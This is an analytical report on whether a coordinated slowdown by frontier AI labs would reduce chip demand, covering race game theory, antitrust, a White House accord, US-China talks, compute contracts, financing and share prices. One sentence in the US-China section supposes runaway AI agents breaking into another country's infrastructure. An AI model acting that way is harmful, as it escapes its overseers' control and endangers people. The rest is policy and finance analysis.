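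### Which game the players think they are in

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that such power would also make racing dangerous. A rival fearing that advantage might attack before the project was finished, the system would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. On those assumptions, each side should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to.

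*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when one game turns into the other, assuming racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A simplified case with two equally capable states illustrates this. Let a safe win be worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later and expects 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. If the rival pauses, pausing too is better once C is above about 2.3, meaning a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to about 1.3.

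So the less the winner takes from the loser, the easier it is to agree on a pause. But President Trump said at the White House in September that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* observes that remarks like this assume the winner's advantage is as large as possible, which makes agreement hardest.

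Roussel and colleagues also find a case that neither table covers, in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The New Indian Express sees this situation in Amodei's plan for China, since he asks American labs to slow down while export controls on chips hold Chinese labs back. In the model, the situation ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear.

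All of this is about states and superintelligence, so it applies only loosely to companies. A company can lose its customers in a single quarter, while the dangers are more distant and shared by everyone, which pushes labs towards a prisoner's dilemma. However, at least one lab has described itself as being in a trust dilemma. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a market-leading AI company as saying it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same.

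### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Slowing down gets harder with more than two labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. If the winner's level of precaution is s, it succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

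Enmity, e, also matters. It measures how much a team hates losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The outcome also depends on μ, the top of the range from which the model draws teams' capabilities. When μ is large, capability decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how careful each team will be under three assumptions about what the teams know. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every one of the n teams chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. If everyone knows everything, the leading team takes precautions of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to 1. A bigger lead makes the leader safer, because it can afford the delay. Setting μ at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

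| Number of teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The number of teams makes the biggest difference here, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

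Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when labs know where their rivals stand, because a leader with a rival just behind has a reason to drop its precautions. Frontier labs already know a lot about each other, since outsiders publish benchmark scores soon after each release. But an agreement to slow down needs more openness, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The solution is probably to let inspectors see a lab's precautions without telling its rivals how good its unreleased models are.

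The model does not include chips. Its teams cannot make binding agreements, so it describes what happens when coordination fails. It also treats every precaution as a loss of speed. That fits delaying a training run much better than hiring evaluators, which barely slows a lab.

### Would rivals fill the gap?

Customers can move. Retool left Anthropic for OpenAI over reliability alone, and many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract. Rivals also have an incentive to take them. Ives argued that Meta and others would use a slowdown to catch up, and mentioned that the Chinese lab Z.ai was still raising money. Roytburg reports that Z.ai had raised another $5 billion over the weekend of Amodei's essay. That is a lot for a smaller lab, but it equals only about six weeks of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. The fundraising shows that investors still want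 to back a challenger, but not that a challenger can replace a frontier lab's demand for chips.

The followers are close behind in capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap may be wider on other measures, and the labs also have stronger unreleased models. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, a customer who left one of them would probably go to the other.

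Rivals also need chips to fill the gap when a lab slows down. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic had about 1 million H100 equivalents. If research used 60% of that, cutting research computing by two-thirds would have freed about 0.4 million. The four other big labs had roughly 5.4 million together, so they could have taken up the freed computing by growing 7% more than planned. If OpenAI had made the same cut, the two labs would have freed about 1.1 million. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would then have needed to grow by nearly 30% more than planned, and they might not have found the money or the customers for that.

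Chinese labs matter more to the politics than to chip sales. Lambert and Sun, two AI writers discussing the essay in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, described Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi) as pressing on. But these labs could not simply rent the computing power that American labs gave up. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that sellers now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. If Chinese labs sped up while American ones slowed, a good part of the extra spending would go to Chinese chipmakers, and Nvidia would not get back all the sales it lost.

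So Ives is probably right that one lab slowing down would have little effect on chip sales. His argument about China helps explain why American labs might refuse to slow, but it is weaker support for the claim that someone else would buy Nvidia's chips if those labs did slow.

### Who has refused

China rejected Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto writes. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. The suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay, and a Chinese lab that accepted those terms would be agreeing to stay behind.

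Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the essay, according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* quotes him calling the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". His refusal matters because two of Amodei's three steps depend on the government.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said on 18 September that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He has a large financial interest in that view, because Nvidia's sales depend on labs and hyperscalers continuing to buy. A few weeks earlier, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control,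 which is close to what Amodei proposed. Huang now puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

None of these people run the labs that would have to slow down. But they affect what each lab expects its rivals to do, and those expectations decide the outcome of the trust dilemma.

### How much of its lead a lab can spend

A leading lab that slows down alone can delay its own progress by no more than its lead before a rival passes it, however gently it slows. If it leads by L months and slows to a fraction f of its rivals' speed, they catch up after L / (1 − f) months. With a three-month lead and half speed, they catch up in six months, when the lab is three months behind its old schedule. At three-quarters speed they take a year, but the lab is still only three months behind.

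Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If the lead over China is close to Raschka's three months, American labs could not gain that much time from their lead alone. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would need a deal with China.

The limit is less strict than the formula suggests, because a lab that catches up by distilling the best models has less to copy when those models stop improving. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that America's lead is larger than Amodei implies, at least in terms of China's ability to push the frontier forward itself. Chip controls could also lengthen the lead, which is why Amodei wants them alongside pacing, but they make China less willing to cooperate.

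A lab with a three-month lead would lose half of it if it stopped completely for six weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay sets the company back much less, because it applies only to pretraining.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one lab can start a "race to the top" by showing that a responsible practice is possible, because competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes the others to copy it. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, commercial pressure makes every lab cut corners. Amodei describes asking people who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he writes, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

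In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than slowing. If staff and customers gave a lab more than one extra point for slowing, it would slow even while others raced.

OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators, which no law required, is the best evidence for the theory. It shows that labs respond to each other's example. But using outside evaluators reduces a lab's lead very little, so the promise is weak evidence that labs would match a step that reduces it much more, such as a deep cut in research computing.

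Amodei admits a tension in his "race to the top" theory. A lab can do more to raise other labs' safety standards when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from good enough, so spreading them isn't worth accelerating capabilities. He adds that a lab can lead by example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. If labs compete on safety while also trying to stay ahead, that is good for chipmakers, because the labs keep buying computing power.

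### What an agreement would need

Labs that make an agreement need a way to check on one another, which Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies to Amodei's banking comparison that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. The prisoner's dilemma supports Karpf's point. If inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability q and the penalty is P, cheating leaves the lab worse off once qP is more than one point. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating need a penalty of more than two points, which is all a lab gets when both race. With no penalty, racing remains the better choice even if inspectors catch all cheating.

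The inspectors also need to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An inspector with a contract like that has a reason not to upset its client.

Deciding what to inspect is harder still. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range missiles. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre training its successor model looks just like one answering everyday questions. It adds that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. Katzke and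 Futerman are more hopeful, because they think a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian uses of AI. Their argument applies to a dedicated state project, but not to companies that do research and serve customers on the same chips. An agreement between companies would therefore need inspectors inside the labs, with logs like the ones Larsen and Dean propose.

Government backing would solve several of these problems. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI development because it also covers labs that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A law could also penalize labs that don't comply. ChinaTalk's panel doubted that voluntary arrangements would last without legislation. The American Conservative objects that new companies could not afford to comply with heavy rules, which would shut them out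 and leave Anthropic and the other incumbents as a cartel. If so, regulation would make a slowdown more likely to reduce chip sales, because fewer newcomers could make up for the incumbents' lost demand.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, and a deal between labs to improve their models more slowly can look like such an agreement. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

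On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. A joint slowdown could leave subscribers paying the same price for models that improve more slowly, which is the sort of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep rival executives from meeting. A Lawfare contributor had argued in March that uncertainty about antitrust law, whether justified or not, was discouraging labs from working together on safety, and thinks a coordinated pause raises this problem most acutely.

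But few experts outside the labs want an antitrust exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request "a ruse" and suggest a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead.

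Each lab can still act alone and announce it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with evaluators. Guidance might make it safe for them to share safety methods and incident reports. Common limits on speed or research computing are harder to arrange, and they are the measures that would affect demand for chips. If Congress set the limits, much of the problem would go away, because each lab would be obeying a law instead of keeping an agreement with its competitors. The present administration seems unlikely to support such a law.

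### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. IANS quotes much of the text, in which they promise four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and hacking by the models themselves.
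- An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law "over time".

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's four layers limits speed,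 training or computing power, so a lab could keep every promise and still double its research.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the event but did not sign. Their companies own many of the chips that Anthropic and OpenAI rent. Huang signed, which did not conflict with his call for speed. The accord makes it a little easier to check what labs are doing, but it gives chipmakers no reason to expect fewer orders.

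### The agreement with China

The New Indian Express describes Amodei's approach to China as a ladder with four levels, with the speed limit on the third and a full pause at the top.

Trump and Xi Jinping have barely begun to act together on AI. At their September summit they agreed to start a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up what a White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, called a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

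The channel commits the two governments only to talk, and its terms are vague. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If runaway AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack.

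In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and the new chip rules took effect that day. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

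Regular contact may slowly make each government more confident that the other would keep a promise, and they need that confidence to resolve the trust dilemma. So far, neither has asked the other to slow anything down.

### What each outcome means for chip demand

By Epoch AI's estimates, the five biggest labs together had about 6.4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 14 million installed worldwide. The rough comparison in the table assumes that each lab used 60% of its computing power for research, which is probably too high for Google and Meta, and that a lab that slows down cuts that research computing by two-thirds.

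| Who slows | Share of the world's computing power freed | Who would probably take it | Likely effect on total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | No one | Demand grows as planned |
| Anthropic alone | 3% | OpenAI, Google and other rivals | Almost none |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 8% | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and waiting customers | A small dip at most |
| All five American labs, but not China | 18% | Waiting customers and smaller labs, with little going to China | Slower growth unless the queue is long |
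| American and Chinese labs together | More than 18% | Waiting customers | The largest effect, because the fear of falling behind fades too |

The more a slowdown would reduce chip demand, the less likely it is. A lab can slow down alone at any time, but rivals would make up most of the lost demand. A slowdown by all five American labs would need either legislation or a waiver, and one that included China would also need a treaty. By December 2026 the labs had taken modest steps separately, but no agreement limited anyone's research.

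Rivals would also find it harder to replace the lost demand under a law covering anyone who trains a frontier model than under a voluntary agreement among five labs, which would leave Amazon, Microsoft and any well-funded newcomer free to race. The September inference is therefore strongest for a legally required slowdown, which Trump has ruled out for now.

Labs that slow down together might still keep buying chips. If a lab gave up its chips under an agreement that then collapsed, and needed a year to get the same capacity back, a rival that had kept its chips would have a year's head start. The leading labs are only a few months apart, so giving up the chips would be rash unless the lab expected the agreement to last. Lifland's fallback plan also requires labs to keep their chips, because if talks with China failed, he would have American labs resume development as slowly as they could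 without losing.

If a lab leaves its chips idle during a slowdown or uses them for safety work, chipmakers keep its orders and lose none from other buyers. If it uses them to serve customers, the price of renting chips falls and chipmakers lose some orders from other data centre owners.

An agreement the labs don't trust could do the least harm to chip sales, because each lab would slow its research but keep buying hardware in case the others broke their word. A well-policed agreement that everyone expected to last would remove that reason to buy, and could reduce demand by more than the cut in research alone would.

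## How far contracts, building times and finance fix future purchases

A lab that wants fewer chips can't cut its purchases right away, because it has signed contracts for years ahead. Other companies have borrowed money and begun building because of those contracts. So the sixth premise, that buyers order less when labs need less computing power, depends largely on timing. Signed contracts could keep orders going long after a slowdown starts, but nervous lenders could also stop orders before any lab has cut its research.

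### From a contract to a chip order

A lab usually rents computing power on a contract lasting several years, often at an unfinished site. The cloud firm borrows against the contract, since the lab's payments will repay the loan. It then orders chips to arrive when the building and its power supply are ready.

According to ITPro's *Reports*, a developer unveiled plans for the Monarch campus in West Virginia in January 2026. Nscale, a British cloud firm founded in 2024, announced in March that it had bought the developer and signed Microsoft as the first customer. In late August Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts there, starting in late 2027. That start date is about 15 months after Anthropic signed and about two years after the plans were unveiled. The campus will burn natural gas to make its own electricity, so it needn't wait for a grid connection.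 Anthropic committed to Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips before they had shipped, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*.

The wait was much shorter where the chips already existed. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), shows Anthropic's capacity increasing in May and June, right after the two companies signed. The longest waits were for new buildings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a July filing by the data centre developer TeraWulf that records a 20-year lease on a site in Kentucky. Forkast gives the date for the AMD chips, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the date of the Microsoft agreement.

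| Anthropic's supplier | Agreement | Capacity or payments start | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (chips already running) | May 2026 | May to June 2026 | Weeks |
| AMD | July 2026 | First half of 2027 | 6 to 11 months |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | From 2027 | At least 9 months |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 | 12 months |
| Nscale | August 2026 | Late 2027 | About 15 months |
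| TeraWulf | By July 2026 | During 2027 and 2028 | 6 months to 2½ years |

Anthropic told investors that it typically benefits from capacity 12 to 18 months after buying it, according to Tom's Hardware. If it had stopped signing contracts on the day of Amodei's essay, new capacity would probably have kept arriving as planned until some time between September 2027 and March 2028.

That delay matters for chipmakers' forecasts. Broadcom, which co-develops Google's AI chips (TPUs), expects its AI chip revenue to double from about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). Fiscal 2028 begins in November 2027, so with a wait of 12 to 18 months, much of that year's revenue would come from contracts that labs sign after September 2026. Existing contracts therefore protect Broadcom's fiscal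 2027 revenue much better than its fiscal 2028 revenue.

### What Anthropic had agreed to by September

Six days before the essay, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* added up Anthropic's recent agreements. They came to about 14.8 gigawatts, of which Google and Amazon were to supply 11, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд*. The total is nearly eight times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic had earlier told investors that it planned to spend $180 billion on renting servers up to 2029.

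The $517 billion is spread over many years, and Anthropic may not pay all of it, because it can cancel some of the deals, such as SpaceXAI's. The tally may also be too low, since The Information says there may be other deals that are not public. It is also hard to convert the tally into a number of chips. Nscale's price works out at about $98 billion per gigawatt for six years. On those terms, 14.8 gigawatts would cost nearly $1.45 trillion, almost three times the tally. Some of the deals probably cover only a building and its power supply, and Anthropic published no dollar figure for others, including April's agreement with Google and Broadcom.

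Anthropic's draft prospectus is a better source for what the company owes. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. This figure is close to The Information's total only by coincidence, because that total includes Nscale and other suppliers that are not among the six.

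### Which promises Anthropic could get out of

Under take-or-pay terms, a buyer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. If it had planned to spend $150 billion and a slowdown cut its needs by 40%, to $90 billion, it would still owe $110 billion. Its spending would fall by $40 billion instead of $60 billion.

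Below the minimum, each extra hour of chip time costs the lab nothing, so the lab has a strong reason to move idle research chips to customers or safety work, even if that work earns very little.

The draft prospectus and the later public version give these terms for the six partners:

| Partner | Amount in the draft | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in lease payments | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
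| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | The same, for a breach by Microsoft |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Until 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
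| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only for a breach by AMD, but the contract fixes no dollar amount |

The first four rows make up the firm 80%. Broadcom, Google and Amazon account for 92% of it, and most of the chips behind it are probably Google's and Amazon's own designs, although the Amazon contract doesn't specify a chip. Nvidia supplies the chips at SpaceXAI, the contract Anthropic can leave most easily. Anthropic's contracts therefore protect Broadcom's future sales much better than Nvidia's.

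If a tenant cancelled its contract with SpaceXAI, Nvidia's past sales would stand, since SpaceXAI has already bought many of the chips. But SpaceXAI would need new tenants and would have less reason to buy more chips. The Nscale contract is firmer, but Anthropic pays only as Nscale delivers working capacity, and it can end the contract if Nscale misses its targets.

Some agreements work a little like options, which let the buyer take more capacity but don't require it to. AMD's figure assumes that Anthropic takes all of the initial capacity. Anthropic estimated that it would pay $125–150 billion for further TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, but the amount depends on how much capacity suppliers make available.

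Even the firmest contracts don't directly oblige a cloud firm to buy chips. If Anthropic used less than its minimum, Amazon could rent the spare chips to others, charge Anthropic for the shortfall and order fewer chips the next year. Broadcom's leases come closest to fixing chip orders because they cover particular equipment. But in April, according to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom told investors that Anthropic's use of a planned 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 depended on the AI company's continued commercial success.

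Other companies' filings confirm parts of this account, including SpaceX's 90-day exit terms and TeraWulf's lease, but not all of it. For example, capefearadvisors notes that a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings.

### When the payments fall due

Anthropic's total obligations had reached $900.9 billion by November, with payments running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. BOL News' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing at about $5 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $20 billion. Even if Anthropic signed no new contracts, its payments would have to rise to about 3.5 times that rate within a year. Epoch AI's figure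 for recent spending is nearly twice as high, but payments would still have to rise by about three-quarters.

After that first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in late October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's profit margins could shrink if demand slows, because its commitments are long and its customers can leave at any time.

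By a rough calculation, Anthropic could keep paying for computing until about the end of 2029 even if a slowdown froze its sales at $81 billion. If 70% of those sales went on computing, the company would be short by $14 billion in the first year and about $60 billion in each later year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September. The real payments probably start lower and climb, which would make the money last a little longer, and November's share sale added much more cash. A default in 2027 therefore looks unlikely even if sales stopped growing, but Anthropic would have strong reason to sign fewer new contracts well before its cash ran out.

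### OpenAI and the hyperscalers

Parekh puts OpenAI's planned computing at about $750 billion, compared with $517 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so investors can't see how much of the $750 billion the company must pay regardless of use. Its plans could therefore include far less firm demand than Anthropic's smaller total.

Contracts with the labs cover only part of the capacity that hyperscalers build. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon over ten years equal about half of what Amazon spent on property and equipment in the year to September 2026. Amazon must build enough to deliver what it has promised, but most of its spending depends on how much demand it expects. If it expected less, it could cut orders without breaking a contract with a lab.

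### How finance could stop orders sooner

Take-or-pay terms commit a lab to paying for computing power, but they don't oblige lenders to fund the data centres that supply it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its partners rely on outside financing to build data centres and buy chips, and that tighter credit could delay or reduce the capacity it has contracted, according to BOL News. A deal is most vulnerable to tighter credit after the lab has signed and before the cloud firm has raised the money. If talk of slowing down makes lenders doubt a lab's future sales, a project at that stage could stall within weeks, even though the lab still wants the chips.

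Higher interest rates could also reduce chip purchases, though a moderate rise would do less damage than a lender's refusal to lend. A cloud firm that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it in five equal yearly instalments pays $2.44 billion a year at 7% interest and $2.57 billion at 9%. That 5% increase might end a project with a thin profit margin, but a more profitable one would survive it.

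Lower share prices have a similar effect on firms that pay for chips by selling shares. If the price falls by 10%, a firm has to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same sum. Even the biggest buyers use outside money. In June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Chipmakers have responded by backing their customers financially. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows about $35 billion, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees about $29 billion of the debt. According to Forkast, the safest notes carry Broadcom's credit rating instead of Anthropic's. Thezvi lists Anthropic's bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade.

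These guarantees let the lab keep ordering chips when lenders are wary of it. But if the lab failed, Broadcom would lose future orders and also owe money on the old chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes the formula in a similar deal from October. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom covers any shortfall between the sale price of the equipment and 72.5% of the outstanding debt. With $100 outstanding and a sale price of $40, Broadcom would pay $32.50 and the lenders would lose $27.50. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google's chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

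Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its lease payments. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion for five years, it would owe about $65 billion at the lower rate and $77 billion at the higher one. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A slowdown that hurt sales could therefore reduce Anthropic's funding and raise its borrowing costs.

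Amazon's loan terms could encourage Anthropic to keep adding computing capacity during a slowdown. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in three parts, releasing each when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity. If Anthropic took less capacity, it would lose access to some of that money.

Seaport Research's Jay Goldberg says that Nvidia is committing a "massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom has to follow. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co sees "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies", both AI labs, earning enough to support all this financing. If lenders lost confidence in one lab, they would probably look harder at loans to the other, so both could struggle to borrow even if only one had slowed down.

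Stock-market listings give the labs another source of money. Altman has ruled out a listing for OpenAI in 2026, so until at least next year it depends on private investors, lenders and its own sales. Anthropic listed in November at a price above its initial range. Investors were willing to fund a lab whose chief executive had called for slower progress, although he had not yet announced the training delay.

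### Did the labs want to save money?

Labs must pay for one research cycle after another while buying enough capacity to serve customers. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown could ease this financial pressure. Hsiao adds that public evidence doesn't establish that cost motivated the September appeals.

The argument for suspecting the labs' motives for wanting a slowdown rests on the size of their commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualised second-quarter sales. If every lab slowed, each could spend less on research without losing customers to a better rival.

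But Anthropic wasn't short of cash. According to thezvi, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It also signed the Nscale deal about two weeks before the essay, which a company trying to cut its computing bill would be unlikely to do. Because it had committed to so many minimum payments, slowing research would have saved little money in the short term anyway. The savings would have come later, from signing smaller new contracts or using research chips to serve paying customers.

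OpenAI might have had a stronger financial motive, but without its accounts nobody outside the company can test that.

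## Share prices, orders and spending since September 2026

Labs and cloud firms have committed to purchases so far ahead that a decision to buy fewer chips could take a year or more to show up in chipmakers' sales. Share prices respond within hours, but they also respond to other news. New contracts and spending plans are a better guide to whether buyers have started to cut back.

### The fall on 14 September

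The PHLX index of large chip companies' shares closed 5.9% lower on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Nvidia closed down 3.4%, Broadcom and AMD over 4%, and the memory-chip maker Micron over 5% (The Standard, 2026). Some European suppliers fell further. Soitec lost 12.6% and Infineon 7.7%, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

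The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. Shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose by between 4% and 7.4%. They had fallen in earlier sessions because investors feared competition from AI companies, and slower AI progress would give the software companies more time to adapt. Hyperscalers also did better than chipmakers, at least in the morning, when Roytburg reported that Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%.

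Investors sold AI-related companies that would lose orders in a slowdown and bought some others that might save money or face weaker competition, which is roughly what Luria's argument implies.

It is much harder to say how much of the fall in chip shares the lab heads caused. On the same day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and oil rose to almost $106 a barrel. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week at 90%. Higher rates hurt chipmakers because many of their customers borrow to build data centres. They usually hurt software shares too, but those rose. The split between chipmakers and software firms is therefore better evidence than the size of the fall that investors took the talk of slowing seriously.

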